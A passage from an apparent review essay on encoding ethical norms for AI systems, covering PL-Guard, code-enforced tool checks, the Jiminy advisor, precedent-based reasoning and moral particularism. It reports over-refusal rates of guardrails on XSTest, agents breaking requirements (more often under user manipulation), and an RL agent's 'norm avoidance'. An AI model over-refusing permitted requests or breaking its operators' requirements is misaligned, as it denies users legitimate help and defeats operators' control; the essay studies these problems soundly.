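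This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems, because linguists class "You should take an umbrella" as a deontic sentence even though nobody has a duty to carry one. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence requires compliance in all cases, GPT-4o almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without "must". The added words also made no consistent difference in 110 scenarios where someone could not fulfil an obligation.

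Newer models do much better on short problems. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a classic puzzle about checking compliance. For example, the rule is that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, and four cards read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The model has to pick the two cards that could reveal a violation, "blood" and "no gloves". Without worked examples, two open models trained to reason at length before answering, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, solved 100% and 99% of 80 such problems. Models without this training solved between 18% and 78%. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents ask before acting when they should. With the rules in plain language, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98%, which left little room for a structured format to improve the results.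 Both scored 100% with the structured format.

Long rulebooks are harder for language models. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), models received 200 complex rules, five of which were relevant to the case. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 62.5% of the relevant rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that frontier models solved every problem in a section with rules two steps deep, but their accuracy collapsed on chains of exceptions. A logical reasoner avoids both problems because it checks every rule and follows each chain of exceptions to its end. But it still depends on a correct translation into logic and on a person or another system to supply the facts.

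### PL-Guard: a model judges the facts, logic applies the rules

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, divide the work accordingly. A language model estimates what is true of a user's request and the draft reply, and a reasoner derives what the rulebook implies. The system works in five steps:

1. Before use, people write the rulebook in ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts have probabilities. One rule says, roughly, that a reply is unsafe if the request is about weapons and the reply gives instructions. Another says that a refusal is unjustified if the request is educational and harmless.
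2. The language model drafts a reply to the user.
3. For each term in the rules, such as "the request is harmful", the system asks a model whether it is true. It reads off the probabilities q_T and q_F that the model assigns to the answers "True" and "False", and computes p = q_T ÷ (q_T + q_F).
4. ProbLog uses these values to compute how likely it is that each rule's conditions hold.
5. If any rule about unsafe replies scores above 0.5, the system tells the model to refuse or rewrite. If none does but a rule about unjustified refusals scores above 0.5, it tells the model to answer helpfully. Otherwise it recommends keeping the draft.

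One user asked how to blow up a balloon. The model assigned a probability of 0.867 that the draft reply refused the request and 0.621 that the context was harmless. ProbLog multiplied the two to get a probability of about 0.54 for an unjustified refusal, which was just enough for the system to recommend answering.

Multiplying treats the two conditions as independent, which they often are not. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that a request is harmful and 0.7 that the reply contains harmful instructions. The product is 0.49, so the system would allow the reply, even though each condition is probably true and the two tend to occur together. A third condition would lower the product further.

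The system uses only the strongest single rule because several small chances can combine into a large one. The main version has eight rules about unsafe replies. If each had an independent 10% chance of applying, the chance that at least one applied would be 57%. Using that combined figure, the system would block a reply even though no single rule gave much reason to.

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. They compared it with using no guardrail, putting the rulebook in the prompt, and having a judge model check the draft against the rulebook before the first model revised its reply. All four setups used Phi-3-medium, a small model from 2024, and a different model assessed the final replies.

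| Method | Unsafe replies to 200 harmful prompts | Refusals of 250 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Rulebook in the prompt | 0 (0.0%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Model as judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe replies but refused 23 more safe requests, which is about two extra refusals for every extra unsafe reply prevented. That is worthwhile if the unsafe replies explain how to build a weapon, but not if they are merely tasteless.

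It also depends on how common harmful requests are. They make up 44% of XSTest. If they made up 1% of a service's requests and the error rates stayed the same, PL-Guard would refuse about 165 more safe requests for every additional unsafe reply it prevented. The real number would probably be lower, because most ordinary requests sound less dangerous than the safe prompts in XSTest.

The experiment does not establish that logic caused the improvement. The judge gave a simple verdict of safe or unsafe, while PL-Guard used probabilities and a threshold. A judge that gave probabilities could be made stricter by lowering its threshold and might then do as well, but the researchers did not test one. They also tested a minimal version of PL-Guard with only four terms: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply gives harmful instructions, whether it refuses, and whether a sensitive topic comes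 up in a harmless context. This version gave 4 unsafe replies and 41 unjustified refusals. The main version, with 16 terms and many more rules, reduced these only to 1 and 36, and a version with 24 terms did no better. Most of the reduction in unsafe replies therefore came with the four terms in the minimal version.

The clearer benefit is that people can find out what went wrong. One user asked how to obtain another person's official record, and the system let the model explain which government office to contact. The evaluator counted this as unsafe, though the researchers think it was arguably fine. The model had estimated a probability of 0.06 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the draft gave harmful instructions, and ProbLog correctly combined these into a risk of about 0.006. If the reply was a mistake, it came from the model's estimates or the choice of terms. The researchers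 suggest adding terms for other people's records and for whether the user has authorisation.

However, PL-Guard cannot guarantee a safe reply. Its probabilities are uncalibrated, so statements it rates at 0.9 may not be true nine times out of ten. The model may also not follow the recommendation, and the system does not check the final reply.

### Checks that can guarantee something

A guarantee is easier to get when an agent acts through tools, because ordinary code can inspect each call before it takes effect. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight has not left. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how many of an agent's requirements such code can enforce. They argue that a company may need to rule out certain actions completely, even when somebody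 is trying to trick the agent, and that a model's good average behaviour cannot guarantee this.

Researchers examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs, asking the user to confirm an action or using fixed text for a reply, were enough for 88 of these. The other five needed more advanced methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

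The researchers then ran GPT-5 on each set of tasks, with all the requirements in its prompt, and compared its performance with and without the checks:

| Agent | Requirements that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

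The violations counted here are only of requirements that code can enforce. There were none with the checks, because the code rejects every call that would break such a requirement. Without the checks, violations rose to 62% when simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent. The older GPT-4o broke a requirement in 52% of the airline tasks, so better models help, but 20% is still far too high for mistakes that a line of code can prevent.

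The checks did not reduce task success. The gains for the car and medical agents were too large to be chance, though the airline agent's gain was not. Pac-Man, by contrast, got stuck when a supervisor blocked its preferred move. The researchers' explanation, based on the transcripts, is that a blocked call returns an error message naming the broken requirement, which the model uses to find an acceptable alternative. The results also give some support to the idea behind GRACE that a language model can plan around norms without retraining.

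Even an exact check can fail if its inputs are wrong. In the airline experiment, the model fills in the customer's ID, and the code compares it with the ticket. A customer who gave somebody else's ID could pass this check if the model accepted it. Taking the ID from the customer's login would close this gap. In the medical experiment, the researchers left out ten enforceable requirements because they lacked the medical knowledge to write them, for instance to list the right dosage units for each drug.

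The 74% figure applies to requirements that were already fairly precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks and found that 49 stated no requirements. Another 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven stated verifiable requirements, and the researchers took the airline and car requirements from two of these. They had language models write the medical requirements, partly by asking for verifiable rules.

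The researchers had first tried to work out the unwritten rules of other benchmarks from the expected answers, but found contradictions. One benchmark for sales software required the agent to refuse a question about a potential customer as a breach of privacy, but to answer an almost identical question in another task, so no rule could satisfy both. Writing norms down at least exposes such contradictions.

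### Exact facts and matters of interpretation

The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral. Some forbade the agent from making things up. Others prescribed the order of a conversation, which a company could enforce by splitting the agent into several stages. The last group required common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in countless ways.

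A designer can replace such a rule with an exact one. Hong and colleagues mention blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this perfectly, but the rule also blocks compensation for a customer who asks for it by writing "I want my money back".

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes the same trade-off in drug manufacturing. After a production fault, software can ensure that the person who investigates it does not also approve the remedy. It can check that a report rates the fault as minor, major or critical, but not that the rating is correct. Most importantly, formal methods alone cannot verify that the remedy addresses the cause of the fault. The paper is a research agenda and does not test a solution.

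None of these studies sorted ethical norms specifically, so there is no equivalent of the 74% for ethics. The evidence suggests the share would be much lower. Code could not enforce honesty or neutrality, and nearly every term in PL-Guard's rules, such as "abuse" or "harmless context", requires interpretation. Manipulation is no easier to recognise, because the same sentence, such as "Most patients choose this treatment", may be useful information or a way of putting pressure on somebody.

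Code can mainly enforce ethical norms that institutions have already turned into procedures, such as asking for consent, checking authorisation, limiting a dose and requiring a second signature. These procedures protect people, and an agent should not be able to skip them. But a procedure can be completed without achieving its purpose, as when a patient clicks "I agree" without understanding the question.

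Many norms combine both kinds of condition, and a designer can separate them. Suppose the clinic's assistant may share a patient's location only with an emergency service, and only if the patient is in danger. A model has to judge whether the patient is in danger, since that requires interpretation, but code can check the recipient against a list of emergency services. If the model wrongly judges that a patient is in danger, the code still prevents the assistant from sending the location to an advertiser or an abusive partner.

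## Where the norms come from and whose norms they are

The clinic's rule about sharing a location reflects the judgement of someone at the clinic that privacy matters and that an emergency can outweigh it. Another clinic might have judged differently. In *New-Generation AIs Reasoning about Norms and Values*, Markovich, Najjar and van der Torre cite a study of 84 ethical guidelines that found no principle common to all of them. They add that cultures may disagree about who is entitled to choose an autonomous system's norms. A designer could look for norms in ethical principles, in an agreement among the people affected, or in earlier decisions about particular cases.

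### Deriving norms from ethical principles

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) objects to letting a system pick up its values by observing people, because what people do does not show what they ought to do. The paper gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist and misogynistic remarks. A developer could choose better people to learn from, but would need a standard for "better", and taking that standard from the same kind of data would be circular. Studies have found biases even in professional ethicists' judgements. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever these are, would make the argument from people's values to machines' values valid, but that premise is itself a claim about what ought to be and also needs a justification.

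Kim and colleagues therefore divide the work. Ethical principles determine what would have to be true for an action to be acceptable, and data determine whether it is true. Their starting point is an action plan, which has the same if-then form as a conditional norm: if certain reasons apply, the agent will do a certain thing. The plan has to pass three tests:

- **Generalisation:** the agent's reasons could still apply if everyone who had those reasons acted on them.
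- **Autonomy:** the plan does not conflict with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent.
- **Utility:** no available action that passes the other two tests would produce a greater total benefit for everyone affected.

In one of their examples, the designer of a self-driving ambulance plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would get the ambulance to its destination sooner. If C(a) is this reason and A(a) is using the siren and lights, the generalisation test is

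◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that x treats C as justifying A. So the designer must be able to rationally believe that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. Data on drivers can show whether this is true. If most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the plan fails this test. The designer could then add the condition that the trip is an emergency, and the new plan passes if drivers would still give way.

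The generalisation test rejects any plan that works only because few people follow it, and many such plans are harmless. For example, a patient might phone the clinic at eight because the line is quiet then. If everyone who wanted a quick answer did the same, the line would be busy, so her plan fails the test, as the ambulance's did. She could save her plan by describing it as phoning whenever the line is quiet, but allowing this would also let a thief redescribe his plan. Kim and colleagues require the plan to state the most general reasons that the agent thinks justify the action, which is hard for anyone else to check.

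Their autonomy test has a different weakness, which is that it considers only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. In their example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, whereas braking might not cause a crash, even if a crash is likely. The test would give the same answer if braking were 99% likely to kill the driver behind.

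The generalisation test comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this for that purpose". In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) turns the principle into a logic for judging maxims without a list of rules such as "do not lie".

In Olson's main example, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan in order to get money for travel. The logic replaces the names with variables to obtain the universal law that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. It also needs three background facts:

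1. Somebody besides Karli wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the universal law, the person in the first fact makes a false promise. Nobody then believes promises to repay, so such promises bring in no money. But when Karli acts on her maxim, she treats her promise as a way to get money. She therefore wills a world in which her promise both works and does not work, and this contradiction makes the maxim impermissible. By contrast, cutting a willing patient to save the patient's life would still work if everyone with that purpose did it, so it passes without anyone having to write an exception for surgery.

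None of the three facts is a moral claim, but the verdict depends on whether they are correct. Read literally, the third means that a single false promise anywhere makes everyone stop believing promises. Even an honest promise to repay would then fail the test, because nobody would lend money on it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

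The choice of purpose can matter even more. Olson shows that murdering a rival for a job is impermissible, since the murderer could not keep the job if other rivals did the same. But suppose Karli kills Jan simply because she wants Jan dead. Killing would still achieve this if everyone with such a wish acted on it. Under Olson's rules, a contradiction arises only if somebody also wants Karli dead, because Karli would then be willing her own death. Whether the murder is wrong should not depend on that.

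The logic also takes the maxim as input. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder and might pass the test. Choosing the right description probably requires moral judgement, so the logic reduces the moral input people must supply but might not eliminate it.

Both systems supply ethical content, because their principles can rule out plans that nobody has listed. People who dispute a verdict can challenge the facts behind it, and better data may settle the matter, but they have no such remedy if they reject the principles. Kim and colleagues say they don't try to prove that their principles are correct, and they note that the utility test could give priority to the worst off instead of adding up everyone's benefits. Only the designers can revise these choices, although the people affected may provide data about sirens.

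### Agreement among stakeholders: the Jiminy advisor

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) gives the people affected a more direct role by representing each stakeholder with a separate set of norms. A program then compares the arguments that follow from these norms.

In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The norms and observations yield five arguments:

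- **The parents:** smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, and parents should hear about bad behaviour. Once they know, nobody should call the police.
- **The law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and the police should hear about illegal behaviour.
- **The manufacturer:** the company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them to the police unless the law requires it.
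- **The child:** smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour.
- **The sensors:** the smoking was recreational.

One argument attacks another by contradicting its conclusion or one of its assumptions, or by showing that one of its norms does not apply. The program looks for the largest sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that can counter every attack from outside the set. The sensors' argument eliminates the child's. This leaves two sets, one containing the arguments of the law and the sensors, and the other containing those of the parents, the manufacturer and the sensors.

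The program chooses between them by comparing the values behind the norms. Liao and colleagues rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers and health. They consider two ways of comparing sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as a second if, for every value in the second set, the first contains one that ranks at least as high. The law's side wins because it includes legality, so the house calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, the lowest values matter most. Both sides include health, the lowest value, so they tie and the program reaches no decision.

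If the family could put autonomy first, the democratic principle would favour the other set, and the house would tell only the parents, even though the arguments would be the same. The advisor can explain its verdict to everyone involved, but the outcome depends on who sets the order of values. Liao and colleagues expect the authorities that approve such systems to set it, although they would let users choose it for a system that cannot do much harm. They leave open how to settle disagreements about the order. They also worry that a stakeholder who writes norms after seeing everyone else's may gain an unfair advantage.

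A later version does without a fixed order of values. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, first check whether the duties that each stakeholder's norms produce conflict with anyone else's. If they do, the program takes up to three further steps:

1. It compares all the stakeholders' arguments, as in the smart home.
2. It pools their norms, so that one argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
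3. If a conflict remains, it ranks the stakeholders by rules that depend on the situation. For example, the law may outrank the users when there is a serious danger, and the users may outrank the law when there is none.

The second step can produce duties that no stakeholder's norms produce alone. In their example, a smart speaker overhears a threat to society. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally, and under one of the law's norms, such businesses must comply with the GDPR. Together, these norms require the manufacturer to comply. This duty makes the dispute worse, because another of the manufacturer's norms requires the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a danger.

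In a variant of the case, the law permits such businesses not to protect users' privacy. This permission overrides the users' privacy norm and resolves the dispute, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

The advisor always ranks permissions above obligations, whoever proposed them, and a manufacturer could exploit this. Once a dispute reaches the first of the three steps, the manufacturer's norm permitting it to ignore privacy would defeat the users' norm requiring privacy. Ranking the users above the manufacturer in the last step would not help, because that ranking only affects arguments of the same type. The main protection is that the norms are public, so users can object to such a permission before it takes effect. Each stakeholder can revise its own norms, but somebody else has to write the rules for ranking stakeholders. The advisor therefore organises ethical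 views that people already hold, and the rankings add an ethical judgement that the stakeholders may not share.

### From advice to training: π-NoCCHIO

The advisor evaluates one situation at a time. Alcaraz uses the same idea to train a reinforcement learning agent in π-NoCCHIO, the main system in his thesis. Programs representing the stakeholders supply reasons why a norm, such as a ban on speeding, may not apply in the current situation, and why it may apply after all. A symbolic reasoner determines whether the norm is in force, and the agent learns to comply with it when it is.

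Alcaraz tested the system on several versions of a simulated taxi task, recording the agent's rewards and violations during training. Such tests can show whether an agent learns to follow its advisors, but not whether real stakeholders would accept the advice. While developing this system, he identified the problem of norm avoidance, which here would mean that the agent brings about facts that give a stakeholder a reason against the norm.

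Writing down every such reason by hand is a lot of work, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts the reasons from the advisors' decisions, and compared its accuracy with that of a standard classifier. An extracted reason may fit a family's past decisions without being the reason the family had, so the family should be able to inspect and correct it.

### Norms agreed for a role

Jiminy combines norms that each stakeholder has written separately. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people should agree on the norms for each AI system. They criticise the common practice of pooling many people's preferences into a single training target. Pooling hides disagreement about values and confuses what people prefer overall with what they think a system in a particular role should do.

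A patient may prefer the reply that gives her the earliest appointment, but when asked what a receptionist ought to do, she may say that the most urgent case should go first. A clinic that trained its assistant on such preferences would teach it to please whoever is on the phone. Different roles can also call for different norms. The clinic's assistant should treat all patients impartially, while a patient's own AI assistant may take her side in seeking an appointment. Nobody has to decide which of these is the right goal for AI in general.

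Norms that people agree on are a better target than average preferences for systems that serve many people, but using them leaves the hardest part to the procedure for reaching agreement. If a majority is enough, 60% of a clinic's patients could agree to put the other 40% at the back of the queue. If everyone has to agree, the clinic may get no norm on the questions where it most needs one. Steinert and Coggins include tyranny of the majority and outdated norms among seven problems with robots that comply with norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for it.

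In principle, the people who made an agreement can revise it, which is an advantage over norms that only a designer can change. They also supply the ethical content, and contractualism adds the requirement that they can agree on the norms. Someone who is affected but took no part, such as a patient's neighbour, has no such protection unless the procedure includes outsiders.

### Building norms from precedents

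People who can't agree on a general norm may still agree on what to do in a particular case. Courts in common-law countries develop law this way, with each decision limiting what later courts may decide. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023), working with John Horty, proposes that AI systems could acquire norms the same way and discusses a robot childminder as a possible application. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, sees models of this case-by-case reasoning as a middle way between having experts write norms by hand and having a system learn them from data, because each of those approaches falls short in scalability or transparency.

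The method uses Horty's reason model. As *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines it, a precedent is a triple (s, X, x), where s is the set of relevant factors in the case, x is the decision, and X contains the factors that the decision-maker gave as the reason for it. Each factor favours one side. Suppose a parent has made two decisions about whether a child may watch television:

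| Factors in favour | Factors against | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework is finished, a friend is visiting | It is late, there is school tomorrow | Yes | Homework is finished |
| A favourite programme is on | It is late, there is school tomorrow | No | There is school tomorrow |

The first decision implies that finished homework outweighs the late hour and school combined. The second implies that school outweighs a favourite programme. A later decision must not contradict these rankings.

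One evening the child has finished her homework and her favourite programme is on, but it is late and there is school tomorrow. The robot has to say yes. If it refused, it would be treating the late hour or school, or both together, as more important than finished homework, contrary to the first precedent. If the child also has a fever, the robot could refuse because of the fever or say yes, and neither answer would contradict either precedent. The robot should therefore ask the parent, whose answer becomes a new precedent.

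Like the overseer's corrections in GRACE, this method relies on people giving reasons. If the parent had given none for the first decision, the robot could infer only that finished homework and a visiting friend together outweighed the other factors. That would not determine what it should do on an evening without the friend. The model also ranks sets of factors instead of single ones, so several weak factors can together outweigh a strong one, which Horty's ranking of defaults does not allow.

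Now suppose the other parent refuses to let the child watch television even though her homework is finished, giving school as the reason. The two parents' rankings contradict each other. The standard model assumes that precedents never conflict, but *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) generalises it to precedents that do. The robot can then keep using both parents' decisions, although the model does not determine which parent was right.

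Anyone whose decisions count as precedents can add to the norms, so a family or a clinic can build them up without first agreeing on a complete code. But unless somebody has the authority to overrule it, a careless early decision binds everyone until a case arises with a new factor that justifies a different result.

The ethical content comes from the people who decide the cases and from whoever lists the factors. Some factors are open to dispute. For example, whether the homework is finished may depend on whether the child has answered every question or only tried to. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a version of the model that includes such intermediate questions between the basic facts and the final issue. A factor that nobody lists cannot affect any decision. If the parents never include the child's own wishes, the robot can follow every precedent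 and still ignore what she wants.

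## Whether ethics can be written as conditional norms

When a norm leads to a bad verdict, people can add an exception or a missing factor and try again. Some philosophers think these revisions would never end, because no set of rules can capture what a good person knows. If they are right, every set of norms will sometimes require the wrong thing, however carefully people write and test it.

### The argument that ethics has no code

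McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a picture of moral reasoning that closely resembles detachment, in which a good person knows some universal principles, notices a fact about the situation and deduces what to do. He finds it implausible that any adult moral outlook fits this picture. If you tried to write yours down as rules, he argues, cases would inevitably turn up in which applying them mechanically struck you as wrong. This could happen even if you had not changed your mind, because the rules might never have expressed everything you thought.

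His example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes somebody else's right matters more. A patient may be upset that he can't have an appointment, but if the clinic has promised it to another patient, giving it to him would be unfair to her. You therefore can't apply a norm about kindness correctly unless you also understand fairness and anything else that might matter. An engineer who writes one norm for each virtue and tests each separately will miss this dependence.

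McDowell also draws on Wittgenstein's example of someone who is told to keep adding 2. The person writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing the person wrote before 1,000 ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic we should not assume that a mental mechanism guarantees how a person will continue. Consistency in ethics therefore need not come from a formula either.

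This argument threatens explicit norms less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that the argument seems to apply wherever people use concepts, so it does not show that ethics is special. It seems to apply even to adding 2, which computers do reliably. The encyclopedia also notes that a speaker can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar follows rules. Good people may likewise see what to do without consulting principles, and principles may still describe what they see. McDowell's prediction that exceptions will keep turning up is a more serious problem for designers.

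### Reasons that depend on context

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. Philosophers call this view holism about reasons. For example, a remark's humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. It can be a reason to make the remark if the audience is appreciative, but may no longer be one if the remark is also offensive. Dancy concludes that moral judgement does not depend on having a suitable supply of principles.

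That conclusion does not follow from holism, because the variation may itself have a pattern. Two rules are enough for part of the example:

- If a remark is funny, that is a reason to make it.
- If a remark is offensive, its being funny is no reason to make it.

Horty's default logic can express rules of this kind, and he discusses Dancy's argument in *Reasons as Defaults*. Dancy replies to such proposals that if holism is true, any principles that fit all the cases would be "cosmic accidents". This gives designers reason to doubt that they will find a complete set of principles, but it does not prove that there isn't one.

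Particularists usually deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that this makes it unclear what it means for a consideration to "count in favour" of anything. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, worry that under particularism an enormous range of considerations could be reasons. If so, an assistant booking an appointment would first have to consider whether even the colour of the patient's coat was relevant in this case.

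Some reasons also seem to count the same way in every case. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that it always counts against an action that it causes suffering to a non-rational being. But other reasons can outweigh that suffering, so the verdict can still vary. For example, a vet should usually give a dog an injection even though it hurts.

### Do exceptions answer the objection or concede it?

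In 1930 W. D. Ross proposed a middle position. He listed prima facie duties, such as gratitude, that always count but can be overridden by a more important duty. He did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do overall. In defeasible logic terms, Ross supplies rules but no fixed ranking of them, so somebody would have to judge each conflict.

Other philosophers put the exceptions into the principle itself. On Richard Holton's account, "lying is wrong" means that an action is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. A defeasible reasoner similarly assumes that nothing overrides a rule when it finds no stronger one. But Holton's clause covers every true moral principle, including those nobody has thought of, while the reasoner checks only the rules it has been given.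 If the clinic forgot to write an exception for emergencies, the reasoner would treat an ambulance crew's request as an ordinary case and withhold the patient's records.

Adding exceptions therefore answers the objection only if the list of exceptions is finite. If it isn't, each addition corrects one verdict but also confirms McDowell's prediction. Holton holds a kind of particularism on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. McKeever and Ridge argue that there must be a finite pattern, since otherwise nobody could judge new cases as reliably as wise people do. Their critics reply that wise people may not be that reliable, especially in circumstances unlike any they have met. Nobody has settled this dispute, and it is hard to see how testing software could settle it.

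A designer can ask the easier question of whether a code is good enough for one role. The clinic's assistant books appointments, passes on messages and calls for help, so its code does not need to cover when a person may break a promise to a dying friend. Staff could review a sample of its decisions each month and count how many require a new exception. If the number falls close to zero, the code is probably adequate for routine work, whether or not ethics as a whole can be written as a code. The sample would contain few emergencies, though, and staff would have to restart the count if the clinic gave the assistant new tasks.

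Rules also have practical advantages over case-by-case judgement. People tend to interpret their duties in their own favour, and a rule they adopted before their interests were at stake makes this harder. Dancy's remedy for this bias is to look at the case again, as hard as one can. Rules may also make people more predictable. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* describes his answer, which compares two imaginary agents. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the relevant reasons. This may be a fair defence of Patty, but a company can't assume that its AI system resembles her, because it still needs to establish that the system is reliable.

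### Exceptions hidden in words

Kim and colleagues call moral reasoning "fundamentally rule-based". They argue that if it is wrong for Jane to lie gratuitously to Mary, it is also wrong for Mary to lie gratuitously to Jane, and a general rule explains both. They add that particularists readily grant that people use rules. But "gratuitously" already excludes every lie told for a good reason, so although the rule may have no exceptions, someone still has to decide which lies are gratuitous.

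The same is true of "do not be cruel". McDowell and others think that the actions we call cruel may have nothing in common that we could describe without moral terms. In that case, nobody could write constitutive norms that define cruelty in terms of observable facts. One possible reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that somebody who knew which actions are cruel might still discover a pattern among them. A classifier might learn to recognise cruelty from examples even if nobody could state the definition, but people could then no longer read that part of the norm base.

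### Clear cases and disputed cases

Even ordinary descriptive words can be hard to apply. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart observes that law depends on people's ability to recognise particular acts and things as instances of general classes, which is easy in some cases and not in others. In his example, a rule forbids vehicles in the park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle or a toy car is one. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the disputed ones its penumbra.

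A longer definition of "vehicle" would settle whether a bicycle counts, but it could not cover every case in advance. Bix (1991) traces Hart's idea to Wittgenstein and to Friedrich Waismann, who used "open texture" for the possibility of vagueness. A word may be precise for everything people have met so far and become unclear when something new appears, such as a delivery drone hovering over the grass.

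Lon Fuller raised a deeper objection in 1958. Suppose some citizens want to put a military truck in perfect working order in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary language. But Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller thought it far from plain that the rule should exclude the truck, or even that the truck counted as a vehicle for the purposes of this rule. To find out, one has to ask what the rule is for. Fuller was thus challenging Hart's view that the words of a rule are enough to settle cases in its core.

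One can defend Hart by saying that the rule clearly forbids the memorial and that the council should correct this bad result with an exemption. This defense keeps the rule's meaning clear and public, but it also means that a reasoner applying the rule can give a wrong verdict even when none of the rule's terms is in doubt.

### Norms that hold to a degree

One response to disputed cases is to use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies it to a rule for a care robot. The robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed. But if she is undressed and highly distressed, it should open them anyway.

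The user decides how much each kind of garment contributes to being dressed. In one example, a dress counts 1, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4 and socks or a hat about 0.1, and the user sets the threshold at 0.8. She counts as dressed in a T-shirt and trousers, which add up to 0.9, but not in just a sock and a hat.

The robot estimates distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each reading can be partly "medium" and partly "high". A table of rules assigns a level of distress to each combination of readings, with 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The robot then computes a weighted average,

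D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

where Dᵢ is the level that rule i assigns and wᵢ is the degree to which the readings match that rule. If they match a rule for medium distress to degree 0.55 and one for high distress to degree 0.45, the result is 0.635. That is also the score in the researchers' case study. They count anything above 0.6 as high distress, so the robot opens the curtains.

The degrees are useful for combining several imprecise readings, but the robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, and it chooses by a sharp threshold of 0.6. A change from 0.59 to 0.61 is enough to make it expose a user whose privacy it would otherwise protect. The threshold is also debatable, since 0.635 is above it but slightly closer to the value for medium distress than to the value for high. The degrees also don't show that the robot is measuring the right thing. A fever might raise a calm person's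 score, and someone crying quietly might have normal readings.

A designer could make better use of the degrees by adding a middle band. Below 0.5 the robot would keep the curtains closed, above 0.7 it would open them, and in between it would call a carer or offer the user a dressing gown. Calling a carer takes staff time, and the carer may not arrive soon enough. The middle band would also miss cases like Fuller's truck, which is a vehicle to degree 1. The doubt there concerns the rule's purpose rather than its wording, so a system that refers only borderline cases to people would decide the case by itself.

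### Norms as limits, values as goals

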